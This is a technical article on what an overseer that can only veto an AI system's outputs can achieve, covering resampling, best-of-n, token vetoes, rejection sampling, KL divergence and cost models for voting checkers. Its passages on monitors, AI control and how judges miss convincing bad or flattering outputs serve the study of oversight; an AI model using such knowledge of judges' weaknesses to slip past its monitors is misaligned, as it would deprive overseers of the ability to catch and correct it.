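# What an overseer that can only veto AI outputs can achieve

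## Vetoing and rewriting: the two kinds of overseer

An overseer of an AI system is the person, program or model that decides what happens to the system's output before it takes effect. A *rewriting overseer* may change the output or substitute its own. A veto-only overseer may refuse what the system proposes, ask for another attempt or pick among attempts, but it writes nothing, so every word and action that gets through comes from the system. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction among existing safety methods. A gate blocks a response whose predicted risk is too high without specifying a replacement, while in revision a separate model rewrites the response.

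Suppose an assistant drafts emails and makes payments for the owner of a small shop. A supplier has sent an invoice for 480 euros, and the owner asks the assistant to pay it and send a polite note. The model inside the assistant is the *proposer*. The overseer sees each draft and payment order before it goes out. It decides whether to release them using a *judge*, which may be a simple test of whether the amount matches the invoice, a classifier that sorts outputs into good and bad, or a reward model that scores each output for quality. The overseer *vetoes* a proposed output when it refuses to release it and supplies no substitute.

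Google's Chrome browser has an overseer of nearly this kind. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planning model that proposes each step of a web task and a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that approves or rejects it. If the critic rejects a step, the planner stops or plans again. Before making a purchase or sending a message, the agent also tries to pause and either get the user's permission or ask the user to carry out the step. Unlike the critic, a user who can take over in this way is a rewriting overseer.

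### Outputs as a probability distribution

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, in the light of the request and the text so far, and the software draws the next token according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, as Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) set out in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*:

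p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

If a draft has a 0.6 probability of starting with "Dear", and "Maria" has a 0.5 probability of following "Dear", then the draft has a 0.3 probability of starting with "Dear Maria". The *base distribution*, p, is the set of probabilities of all possible outputs before any oversight. The same request can produce a good draft on one attempt and a bad one on the next, and a veto-only overseer depends entirely on this variation to get a better output.

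Oversight changes the distribution of what comes out, and *KL divergence* measures how far. For a new distribution q, it is the average, over outputs drawn from q, of the logarithm of q(y)/p(y):

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

The divergence is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2. Suppose the proposer writes a formal note half the time and a casual one half the time. If only formal notes are released, the divergence is log(1/0.5), which is 1 bit or 0.69 nats. If 90 in 100 released notes are formal, it is 0.53 bits.

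The *support* of a distribution is the set of outputs it gives a probability above zero. If the proposer writes 99% of its notes in English, 1% in French and none in Welsh, its support contains only English and French notes. An overseer that accepts only Welsh notes then has nothing to release, and the KL divergence of any all-Welsh distribution from the base distribution is infinite.

Real language models rarely give an output exactly zero probability. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out that the last step of the computation gives every token some positive probability, so every finite text is in the support unless the software masks some tokens. But many correct texts are so improbable that no realistic number of draws would produce them. The more useful quantity is *coverage*, which is how much probability the proposer already gives to the outputs one wants.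 Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for picking the best of several attempts to succeed.

Coverage can be low even for modest demands. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, for test files for the database program SQLite, only 2 of 500 attempts followed the required grammar, which puts coverage near 0.4 percent. Some of the literature uses a scale on which lower is better. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), for example, measures coverage by the expected number of attempts until an optimal output appears. Below, coverage means the probability itself, so higher is better.

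### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

Suppose that one draft in five is courteous and names the right sum, and that the judge makes no mistakes.

An overseer that can only block, and only once, either releases the draft or releases nothing, which is *abstention*. It stops the bad drafts but doesn't make good ones more likely, so the owner gets a good note one time in five, the same as with no overseer, and otherwise gets nothing.

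If the overseer can ask for a new attempt after a veto, which is called *resampling*, the system can output an approved draft where it would otherwise output nothing. The relative probabilities of the approved drafts stay the same. Watts and Sokol propose such a system in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, where several language models vote on an output and the proposer regenerates it until enough of them approve. Chrome's critic goes slightly further by sending the planner feedback along with the rejection. Unlike a bare veto, feedback changes the text the proposer works from, and so changes p.

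In *best-of-n*, the overseer draws n outputs and releases the one the judge scores highest. The judge has to rank the drafts instead of just passing or failing them, but the owner may get the most tactful of twenty acceptable notes. Best-of-n always releases something, even if all n drafts are bad, unless the overseer can also abstain.

A *token veto* acts earlier, while the proposer is still writing. The overseer forbids particular next tokens, and the software draws from the rest, whose probabilities rise so that they still sum to one. In the shop, the overseer might forbid every digit that would make the sum differ from 480. The method of Einbinder and colleagues forbids each token that would leave the estimated chance of a safe ending below a threshold. An overseer that may forbid all tokens but one at every step can dictate any text in the support, so an unlimited token veto is in effect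 a power to write.

The overseer may instead be able to erase part of a draft and have the proposer write that part again. For example, it could keep the greeting and the thanks, delete everything from the wrong sum onwards, and resample from there. This power includes the token veto, since the overseer could erase one token at a time until a permitted one came up. It also lets the overseer read the finished passage before deciding where to cut. But it works only on outputs that have not yet taken effect, so it can't undo a payment that has already reached the wrong account.

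Rewriting freely is the strongest power. The overseer types "480" itself, or writes the Welsh note that the proposer never would.

Best-of-n ranks above resampling only when the judge can tell good outputs from better ones. If the judge says only yes or no, best-of-n amounts to resampling with a limit of n attempts. Free rewriting ranks more clearly above the other powers, because none of them can produce a text to which the proposer gives probability zero.

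Payments also differ from drafts because they form a sequence, and one payment may be wrong only because of an earlier one. An overseer that watches actions as they come and blocks some of them is called a monitor. Monitors are best suited to enforcing a *safety property*, a rule whose violations can each be identified at a specific point in the sequence, such as "never pay the same invoice twice". Research on AI control, which assumes that the model may work against its overseers, relies partly on monitors that can block actions.

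### Why anyone would accept a veto-only overseer

An overseer that can rewrite outputs can do everything a veto-only overseer can, and more, so we need a reason to prefer one that can only veto. The usual argument for the veto-only overseer depends on two premises that may not hold.

One is that recognising a good output can be easier than producing one. A shop owner who would struggle for an hour to write a tactful reminder to a customer who is late paying can tell in seconds whether a draft has the right tone. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) build a research programme on this idea in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, and list it as an assumption that holds for many tasks but not all. They note that it fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer means answering the question, but holds again if the user also asks for an explanation.

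In 2026, for example, the AI model Fable helped to find a three-variable counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which held that a polynomial map must have an inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant. The counterexample is easy to check, as Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). One computes the determinant, which is −2, and confirms that the map sends three different points to the same point. A brute-force search would have had to make more than 1,300 coefficients zero at once, and Tao thinks such a search would have been highly unlikely to succeed.

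Language models can often recognise plain facts better than they can produce them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained models from four open families, at two sizes each, on invented facts, and found that the models could verify a fact before they could state it. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time, but it accepted a correct score 80 percent of the time and rejected a false one 88 percent of the time. Part of the gap arises because guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost no basketball scores. The gap is still useful. If the same rates held for the model's own answers, vetoing the answers it judged false would raise the share of correct answers among those released from 50 to about 87 percent. That is probably optimistic, because a model's own mistakes are likely to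 be the ones it finds most plausible.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a theoretical counterpart for the case where a language model's own probabilities serve as the judge's scores. The model can learn to tell correct answers from incorrect ones while its probability of producing a correct answer rises by no more than a constant factor, so if that probability was tiny at the start, it can still be tiny after training.

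But some tasks are as hard to check as to do, or harder. Wei grants in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that a diet anyone could propose in a sentence would take years to test. In an extreme case from computer science, it is trivial to write a program that halts, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. Models also have blind spots. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed fact, the models stated the new answer but still accepted the old one. A judge retrained this way on a supplier's new bank account might approve a payment to the closed account as readily as one to the new account.

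The halting example is less damaging to a veto than it seems, because the overseer doesn't have to settle every case. It can reject any output it doesn't recognise as good and wait for a program that clearly halts, or for an email whose every claim it can check. This works as long as the proposer produces enough good outputs that the overseer can recognise, but the overseer will also reject the good outputs it can't recognise.

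The other premise is that an overseer that writes nothing adds no errors of its own. This is true almost by definition of an overseer that can only block once. If it breaks, it might approve everything, which leaves the owner with an unchecked assistant, or reject everything, which leaves the owner with no assistant. It doesn't invent a payment in either case, whereas a faulty rewriting overseer could turn 480 euros into 4,800. Because its task is narrow, a vetoing overseer can also work with less information. According to Parker, Chrome's critic sees only metadata about a proposed action and none of the untrusted web content, so text that an attacker has planted on a page cannot reach it directly.

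Taken more broadly, the premise is false. Blocking an output can itself be a mistake, as when a blocked payment leads to a late fee. Selection can also make a rare error common. Suppose one draft in a hundred contains a flattering falsehood, and the judge scores such drafts above all honest ones. Best-of-n with n = 100 will then release a falsehood about 63 percent of the time, even though the overseer wrote none of the text. An overseer with an unlimited token veto can dictate text, including errors.

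### Reach, cost and the judge

An overseer can fail to get the output it wants for different reasons. It can never get the Welsh note, because the proposer gives that note zero probability. A note in flawless rhyming couplets may be possible but take a million attempts. A note with sound tax advice may turn up on every second attempt, but that doesn't help the owner if the judge can't tell sound advice from unsound. There are therefore three separate questions: which outputs a veto can obtain at all, how many attempts they take, and how reliable the judge must be. A good answer to one does not make up for a bad answer to another. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) separates these questions in a similar way and proves that, with an imperfect judge, some shortfall remains in some cases however many samples the overseer draws.

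Three rates describe a judge that can only accept or reject outputs. The *acceptance rate* is the share of the proposer's outputs that the judge accepts, the *miss rate* is the share of bad outputs that it accepts, and the *false-block rate* is the share of good outputs that it rejects. Suppose the shop's assistant proposes 1,000 payments, of which 50 are wrong, and the judge accepts 5 of the wrong ones and rejects 19 of the 950 right ones. Then 936 payments go out, 5 of them wrong, so the acceptance rate is 93.6 percent, the miss rate is 10 percent and the false-block rate is 2 percent.

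## Blocking and resampling: what can be reached and what it costs

Suppose first that the overseer sees a single draft and can only release or block it. Let p(y) be the probability that the proposer writes the text y. The owner receives y only if the proposer writes it and the overseer accepts it, so the owner receives y with probability at most p(y). This holds for every text and every acceptance rule, so the overseer can make no text more likely. All the probability it removes from bad drafts goes to abstention. The share of good notes among those sent rises, but only because the shop sends fewer notes.

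### The R-fold bound

Suppose the overseer may ask for up to R attempts and release one of them, by any rule it likes. Let A be any set of outputs, such as all notes that rhyme. A note from A can go out only if at least one of the R attempts lands in A. Each attempt does so with probability p(A), and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). So

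P(the released output is in A) ≤ R × p(A)

Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, prove this bound for every way of picking one of n draws. If one draft in a thousand rhymes, an overseer with 20 attempts can't get a rhyming note more than 20 × 0.001, or 2 percent, of the time, however good its judge. The bound is nearly exact for rare outputs. An overseer that releases a rhyming note whenever it sees one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.001)^20, or 1.98 percent. The bound is loose for common outputs. With five attempts at a note that is good one time in five, the bound is 100 percent, but the highest achievable success rate is 67 percent.

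The bound also covers best-of-n, which has its own exact formula. It limits harmful outputs as much as desirable ones, so it can serve as a safety guarantee. It holds even when the attempts are dependent, as long as each one, taken by itself, follows p.

If the attempts are independent, the overseer needn't fix R in advance. Goc and Flamich (2024), in *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*, study the same problem for data compression and show that the average number of attempts can replace R. The released output is in A only if, for some k, the overseer reaches attempt k and that attempt lands in A. Whether it reaches attempt k depends only on the earlier attempts, so both happen with probability P(at least k attempts) × p(A). Summing over k shows that the released output is in A with probability at most p(A) times the average number of attempts. An overseer that makes 20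 attempts on average therefore can't raise the probability of any set of outputs more than twentyfold, even if it occasionally makes thousands.

### Resampling until a draft passes

Now give the overseer a yes-or-no judge and no limit on attempts. Let S be the set of outputs that the judge accepts, and a = p(S) the acceptance rate. An accepted text y goes out on attempt k if the first k − 1 drafts fail, which has probability (1 − a)^(k−1), and the next draft is y. Adding up all the attempts on which this could happen gives

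q(y) = p(y) × [1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …] = p(y) / a

for texts in S, and zero for all others. This is the base distribution *conditioned* on S, or what the proposer writes on those occasions when it writes something acceptable.

Resampling after each veto makes every acceptable text more likely by the same factor, 1/a, where a is the probability that an output passes the test, so the relative odds of any two acceptable texts don't change. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is 100 times more likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America than in Africa. If both sentences pass the test, the first is still 100 times more likely after resampling. According to *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025), conditioning is the only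 method that preserves the relative probabilities of all acceptable outputs.

The cost follows from the same sum. The overseer always makes a first draw, makes a second with probability 1 − a, a third with probability (1 − a)², and so on, which comes to 1/a draws on average. The KL divergence is also easy to find, because q(y)/p(y) equals 1/a for every text that can go out, and the average of a constant is that constant:

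KL(q ‖ p) = log(1/a) = log(average number of draws)

If the judge accepts one draft in 1,000, the overseer needs 1,000 draws on average and moves the distribution by 6.9 nats, or about 10 bits. Each further bit doubles the number of draws, so 20 bits take about a million draws and 30 bits about a billion.

The number of draws needed in a single case can differ widely from the average. At this acceptance rate, there is a 37 percent chance that nothing has passed after 1,000 draws, and it takes about 4,600 draws to reduce that chance to 1 percent. An overseer that gives up after R draws abstains with probability (1 − a)^R.

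Even fairly modest demands can take hundreds of draws. Kim and colleagues asked Gemma-2B, a small open model, for 30 tokens of text on no particular subject and accepted only texts containing the string "amazing". One in 435 passed, which is 8.8 bits. They also gave an unhappy opening to GPT-2, a much older model they had trained on short stories, and accepted only very happy last sentences. One story in 200 passed. The SQLite test files that Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked for would take about 250 draws each.

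### Why conditioning is the smallest change

An overseer that wants only acceptable outputs could aim for many distributions besides the conditioned one. For example, it could block everything except one output it prefers. Among all distributions that put their whole probability on S, the set of acceptable outputs, the conditioned one is the closest to the base distribution in KL divergence. Kim and colleagues prove this in a few lines.

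Call the conditioned distribution g, and let q be any distribution confined to S. For every text in S,

q(y)/p(y) = [q(y)/g(y)] × [g(y)/p(y)] = [q(y)/g(y)] × (1/a)

Take logarithms, and average over texts drawn from q:

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ g) + log(1/a)

The last term doesn't depend on q. The term before it is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q = g. So the minimum is log(1/a), reached only when q = g.

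Suppose that one draft in 1,000 is acceptable and that the favourite note appears once in 100,000 drafts. Releasing any acceptable draft takes 1,000 draws on average and 10 bits of selection, while waiting for the favourite takes 100,000 draws and 16.6 bits. The extra 6.6 bits are KL(q ‖ g), the selection beyond what the rule requires.

When Kim and colleagues asked the proposer in the prompt to use the word "amazing" and vetoed the drafts that didn't, far more drafts passed, but the released texts were less varied and the word tended to come near the beginning. They got better results by training the model to imitate the conditioned distribution and then vetoing its failures. This raised the acceptance rate from 0.23 to 41.6 percent with little distortion. The veto was still necessary because fine-tuning never brings the probability of a token all the way to zero.

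This kind of training can't always reproduce what the veto does. Kim and colleagues imagine a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a filter that checks the solution. A model that wrote only correct pairs, with exactly the probabilities they have after filtering, would reveal which puzzles have solutions. No efficient token-by-token model can match those probabilities in general if P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve.

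### Randomised vetoes

The owner doesn't always want the smallest change. Suppose that 70 percent of drafts are curt, 30 percent are warm, and all of them are acceptable. A yes-or-no veto can let through both kinds in their original proportions or block one kind entirely, but it can't produce an even mix. An overseer that can veto at random can produce one by releasing every warm draft and a random three in seven of the curt ones, so that out of 100 drafts, 30 warm and 30 curt ones pass.

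In general, let the overseer accept the text y with probability α(y). The acceptance rate is then a = Σ p(y)α(y), and the same sum over attempts as before gives

q(y) = p(y) × α(y) / a

Since α(y) is at most 1, the ratio q(y)/p(y) is at most 1/a. A randomised veto can therefore produce only distributions whose ratio to the base distribution is bounded.

The converse also holds. Suppose that q(y)/p(y) ≤ M for every text. The overseer can then set

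α(y) = q(y) / (M × p(y))

which always lies between 0 and 1. The acceptance rate comes to 1/M, and the released texts follow q exactly. John von Neumann described this method in 1951, and statisticians call it rejection sampling. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that many papers on language models use the same name for best-of-n, which can give a different distribution.

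So a randomised veto can reach exactly those distributions whose ratio to the base distribution is bounded, and it takes M draws on average, where M is a bound on the ratio. When M is the largest value of the ratio, no rule can use fewer draws on average, even if it remembers earlier drafts or goes back to pick one of them. This is because some set of outputs has to become M times as likely, or arbitrarily close to that, which takes at least M draws on average by Goc and Flamich's version of the R-fold bound.

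The KL divergence is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)), and no term in that average exceeds log M, so the divergence is at most log M. The two are equal only if the ratio is M for every released text, as it is under a yes-or-no veto. In the shop, M is 5/3, because warm notes go from 30 to 50 percent. The overseer needs 1.67 draws on average, whose logarithm is 0.74 bits, but the KL divergence is only 0.13 bits. For a randomised veto, the KL divergence therefore gives only a lower bound on the logarithm of the average number of draws, and the actual value can be far higher.

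### What the overseer must know, and why the draws must be independent

To apply a yes-or-no veto, the overseer has to recognise the members of S but does not need to know p. To apply a randomised veto, it has to know q(y)/p(y) up to a constant factor. Releasing three in every seven curt notes gives the intended mix only if 70 percent of drafts are curt. If the true share is 50 percent, the same rule makes 70 percent of the released notes warm.

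Huang and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the overseer can see the proposer's probability for each draft as well as the judge's score, and they measure cost by the number of drafts. Even then something may be missing. Often the overseer wants to reweight the base distribution by some score, so that a draft with twice the score becomes twice as likely relative to the others. To turn the scores into ratios, it has to divide them by their average over all possible drafts, which it doesn't know. The algorithm in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) estimates that average from a first batch of 4M × ln(4/δ) drafts, where δ is the chance of failure one is prepared to tolerate. For M = 1,000 and δ = 1 percent, that is about 24,000 drafts before the overseer has considered any for release. (An overseer that knows the highest possible score can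 avoid this step by accepting each draft with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score.)

The overseer also needs a correct value for M. If it sets M too low, the formula gives acceptance probabilities above 1 for some texts. The overseer can accept a draft with probability at most 1, so those texts appear too rarely.

Independence also matters, because a second attempt is worthless if the proposer writes the same draft every time. More often, attempts fail for a shared reason. Suppose the scan of a supplier's invoice is smudged half the time, and the assistant always misreads the sum on a smudged scan and always reads it correctly on a clean one. Half of all first drafts are good, but if the first draft is wrong, every later draft from that scan will be wrong too. The formula 1/a, which would give an average of two draws, therefore doesn't apply.

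A milder form of this problem arises whenever requests differ in difficulty. If half the requests have an acceptance rate of 50 percent and the other half a rate of 0.1 percent, the average rate is about 25 percent, which suggests four draws per request. The actual average is 501, because the easy requests take 2 draws on average and the hard ones 1,000. To predict how many draws it will need, an overseer has to know how the acceptance rate varies across requests, not just its average. If the proposer changes its behaviour in response to vetoes, later drafts no longer follow p.

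### When the ratio is too large

For long texts, the largest ratio, M, can be enormous even when the overseer wants only a slight change. Suppose a letter involves 200 choices between a plain word and a warm one, and the proposer picks the warm word half the time, but the overseer wants it to do so 55 percent of the time. The letter with the warm word in all 200 places must become 1.1^200 times as likely, so M is about 190 million, yet the KL divergence is only 1 nat. M is this large almost entirely because of letters in which nearly every choice is warm, which hardly anyone would see.

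The obvious remedy is to give up on those letters, which is called *approximate rejection sampling*. Block and Polyanskiy analyse it for cases where the ratio is unbounded or impractically large. The overseer picks a cutoff M, rejects every text whose ratio is above it, and applies the usual randomised veto to the rest. The error is the probability that the target distribution gives to the rejected texts. Block and Polyanskiy measure this error by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs.

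In the example, rejecting every letter with more than 126 warm words excludes just under 1 percent of the target distribution. The largest remaining ratio is about 67, so the overseer needs about 68 draws on average instead of 190 million. If it stops after 315 draws, it ends without an accepted letter about 1 percent of the time.

How many draws are enough in general depends on how one measures the distance between the target and the base distribution. If only the KL divergence is known, Block and Polyanskiy's bound for an error of ε is roughly exp(KL/ε) draws, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For the letters and an error of 1 percent, that is e^100, which is useless. The χ² divergence is the average of (q(y)/p(y) − 1)² over drafts from the base distribution. It is more sensitive to large ratios and gives a bound of roughly χ²/ε, which for the letters is about 630, again ignoring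 constants and logarithmic factors.

The KL bound is so weak because it also has to hold for targets that are much harder to reach than the letters. Suppose the owner wants 2 percent of notes to contain a certain joke, which the proposer writes once in 100 million drafts. The KL divergence is only 0.27 nats, less than for the letters. But to come within 1 percentage point of the target, the joke has to appear in at least 1 percent of notes, and by the R-fold bound that takes at least a million draws. Block and Polyanskiy use examples of this form to prove that no way of selecting among the draws can do much better than their bounds in the worst case. If the target gives some probability to texts that the proposer never writes, the error is at least that probability, however many draws the overseer takes.

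### A worked cost model: repeated checking with regeneration

So far we have counted only the cost of drafts, but judges cost money too. Watts and Sokol account for both costs in their voting system, *repeated checking with regeneration*. The n judges vote independently and their answers vary between runs, so the system is a randomised veto in which α(y) is the probability that y gets at least the k approvals it needs.

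The simpler of their two models treats all good drafts as alike and all bad drafts as alike. Let b be the share of drafts that are bad, P_good and P_bad the probabilities that a good and a bad draft win enough votes, and c the cost of one check as a fraction of the cost of one draft. Then

acceptance rate = b × P_bad + (1 − b) × P_good

share of bad outputs among those released = b × P_bad / acceptance rate

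cost per released output = (1 + n × c) / acceptance rate

The last formula is the familiar 1/a, multiplied by the cost of writing and checking one draft.

Watts and Sokol tested the system on a mathematics problem in which a user insists on a wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, ended up with a wrong answer 62 times in 100. A checker running on the same model approved 73 percent of right answers and 21 percent of wrong ones, and one check cost 29 percent as much as one draft. They used six checkers, and their 2026 paper says four must approve an answer, but its predictions fit the formulas only if the threshold is three. The four is probably an error carried over from their 2024 version, in which four disapprovals led to a rejection, so three approvals were enough.

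If release requires three approvals out of six, a right answer passes 95 percent of the time and a wrong one 10.6 percent of the time. The acceptance rate is therefore 43 percent, or 2.3 drafts per released answer. Writing and checking a draft costs 2.76 times as much as writing it alone, so a released answer costs about 6.5 times as much as an unchecked one. Of the released answers, 15 percent should be wrong. In the experiment, 1,000 released answers took 2,405 drafts and cost 6.61 times as much as unchecked ones, and 15.6 percent were wrong. By the same formulas, requiring a fourth approval would raise the cost to 8.8 times that of an unchecked answer and cut the share of wrong answers to under 4 percent.

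That last figure is probably too optimistic, because some wrong answers are more convincing than others and a stricter vote lets through mainly the convincing ones. In a second test, where a customer-service bot had to keep a password secret, the simple model predicted that 2.2 percent of released outputs would be unsafe, but 3.2 percent were. Watts and Sokol's other model, which gives each draft its own approval rate, predicts that each tenfold reduction in wrong answers on the mathematics problem adds the price of 9.9 drafts to the cost, compared with 3.8 in the simple model.

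In both models, the share of bad outputs falls exponentially as the amount of drafting and checking grows linearly. This is because the vote turns into a yes-or-no veto when the number of checkers, n, is large. If the overseer requires approval from 60 percent of the checkers, for example, drafts that more than 60 percent would approve almost always pass, and the chance that any other draft passes shrinks exponentially as n grows. The number of drafts settles at 1/a, where a is the probability that the proposer writes a draft above the threshold. After that, only the number of checks keeps growing, in proportion to n.

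Watts and Sokol prove that this works if the output with the highest approval rate is safe, but concede that nobody can guarantee that when there are so many possible outputs. Even if that output is safe, a very convincing bad output may force the threshold so high that few good drafts pass and 1/a becomes very large. Their estimate that reducing failures to one in a trillion would cost about 109 times as much as an unchecked answer deserves little trust, because it extrapolates from 100 sampled answers, which would probably not include a wrong answer that turns up once in 10,000 drafts. If such an answer convinced every checker, at least one released answer in 10,000 would be wrong, however many checkers voted.

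## Choosing the best of several outputs

Best-of-n, in which the overseer releases the highest-scoring of n drafts, is still a veto, because the overseer rejects the other n − 1 and writes nothing. By the R-fold bound, no output becomes more than n times as likely. But whether a draft is released now depends on the other drafts, so a polite note that would be chosen over three curt ones is rejected if another draft is warmer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the method reranking because it uses the score only to order finished outputs, not to train the model.

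Assume for now that the judge is perfect, so that a higher score always means a better draft.

### The distribution of the winning draft

Let F(y) be the probability that a fresh draft scores no higher than the text y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y only if all n drafts do, which has probability F(y)^n. It scores strictly lower than y with probability F⁻(y)^n. The difference is the probability that y itself wins:

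q(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for outputs with distinct scores. If several outputs share a score, the formula gives the probability of the whole group.

Suppose that 30 percent of the shop assistant's notes are curt, 60 percent are polite and 10 percent are warm, and that the owner likes warm notes best and curt ones least. If the owner picks the best of four drafts, a curt note goes out only if all four are curt, which has probability 0.3^4, or 0.8 percent. A warm note goes out if at least one draft is warm, which has probability 1 − 0.9^4, or 34.4 percent. Polite notes make up the other 64.8 percent. A yes-or-no veto would multiply the probability of every surviving note by the same factor, whereas best-of-4 multiplies the probability of a warm note by 3.4 and of a polite one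 by 1.08, and nearly eliminates curt ones.

The formula is simpler if no two drafts ever tie. A draft's rank, u, is the share of fresh drafts it beats. A fresh draft's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so all n drafts rank below u with probability u^n. The derivative, n × u^(n−1), is the density of the winner's rank. It is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of a draft of rank u, so the very best drafts become n times as likely.

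### How far selection moves the distribution

The KL divergence is the average, over winning drafts, of the logarithm of that factor:

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n over winners. Beirami and colleagues showed that this expression is an upper bound, although researchers had for years treated it as exact for every model.

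Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives a proof that explains why. We can treat any draft as the result of drawing a rank u and then converting it to text by a rule that doesn't depend on n. This conversion can't increase the KL divergence. If the scores vary continuously, so that ties never happen, the conversion preserves the divergence and the bound is exact.

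The bound on KL divergence is loose when drafts tie. If a proposer always gives the same answer, selection changes nothing, so the divergence is 0 for every n, but the bound still grows without limit as n increases. If the proposer gives two answers equally often and one is better, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the bound is 3.17 nats at n = 64. Beirami and colleagues also found the bound to be loose for Gemma 9B, an open model from Google. For questions with little variety in the answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", it was already loose at about 20 drafts.

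The bound is accurate for long and varied texts. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no output has a probability above δ, the true divergence is at most 2n(n − 1)δ below the bound. With n = 64 and no output more likely than one in a million, the difference is at most about 0.008 nats.

For cases in between, they propose an estimator that uses ε, the probability that the proposer gives to the released draft:

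estimate = (1 − ε)^n × [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)^n] × log([1 − (1 − ε)^n] / ε)

Here (1 − ε)^n is the chance that n draws would all miss that draft. If ε is tiny, the first part dominates and the estimate is close to the old formula. If ε is 1, the estimate is correctly 0. The overseer averages the estimate over several runs. In their tests it followed the true divergence closely, although single estimates varied widely when the best output was rare. They conjecture that the estimate's average never falls below the true value. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support this, but they have not proved it.

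### Sixty-four drafts or a threshold

The *win rate* is the chance that the released draft beats a fresh one, with a tie counting as half a win. If there are no ties, each of the n + 1 drafts, including the fresh one, is equally likely to be the best. The fresh one is best with probability 1/(n + 1), so the win rate is n/(n + 1). Ties can only lower the win rate, and in the example with two equally likely answers, it never rises above 75 percent.

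With n = 64, the overseer therefore gets a win rate of at most 64/65, or 98.5 percent, and moves the distribution by at most 3.17 nats.

Alternatively, the overseer could draw drafts one at a time and release the first that ranks in the top 1/64. This is the yes-or-no veto with an acceptance rate of 1/64, so it also takes 64 drafts on average, and its KL divergence is log 64, or 4.16 nats. The released draft is equally likely to fall anywhere in the top 1/64, so on average it beats all but 1/128 of fresh drafts, a win rate of 99.2 percent.

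| Method (no ties) | Average drafts | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at the top 1/24 | 24 | 3.18 | 97.9% |
| Best of 64 | 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| Threshold at the top 1/64 | 64 | 4.16 | 99.2% |
| Best of 173 | 173 | 4.16 | 99.4% |

For the same number of drafts, the threshold loses about half as often. It continues until it gets a very good draft, whereas best-of-64 has a 36 percent chance of producing no draft from the top 1/64. For the same KL divergence, best-of-n wins more often but needs over two and a half times as many drafts. Beirami and colleagues also conclude that best-of-n makes better use of divergence and the threshold of computing power.

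A threshold is the best possible stopping rule if each draft carries a fixed penalty and the overseer knows how scores are distributed, as Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) note in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*. If the best draft so far has a win rate of u against other drafts, the next one beats it with probability 1 − u, and its win rate is higher by (1 − u)/2 on average when it does. Another draft therefore raises the win rate by (1 − u)²/2 on average. Stopping at the top 1/64 is right if the penalty per draft equals 1/8,192 of win rate, or about 0.012 percentage points.

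To use the threshold, the overseer needs to know which score marks the top 1/64 for each request, but reward models often give scores that aren't comparable between requests. Best-of-n needs only the order of the drafts. The threshold is also slower, because the overseer has to judge each draft before the next is drawn, and one request in 100 will need more than 292 drafts. With best-of-n, a server with enough capacity can write all 64 drafts at once. Jacobson and colleagues propose a compromise in which the overseer draws one batch and asks for a second only if the best draft ranks too low. The slower the first batch was, the lower the rank the overseer accepts.

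### The most reward for a given divergence

A threshold is not the only alternative to best-of-n, and some other distribution might get more reward from the same KL divergence. The most that any method can get has a known form. Let r(y) be the score of y, and reweight the base distribution exponentially:

q_β(y) = p(y) × e^(β r(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one and β sets the strength. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that this is the only distribution with the highest average score for its KL divergence. The argument resembles the one for conditioning. For any distribution q, writing out the definitions gives

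β × (average score under q) = KL(q ‖ p) + log Z − KL(q ‖ q_β)

If KL(q ‖ p) is fixed, the average score is highest when the last term is zero, which happens only when q = q_β. Developers often aim for this distribution when they train a model by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

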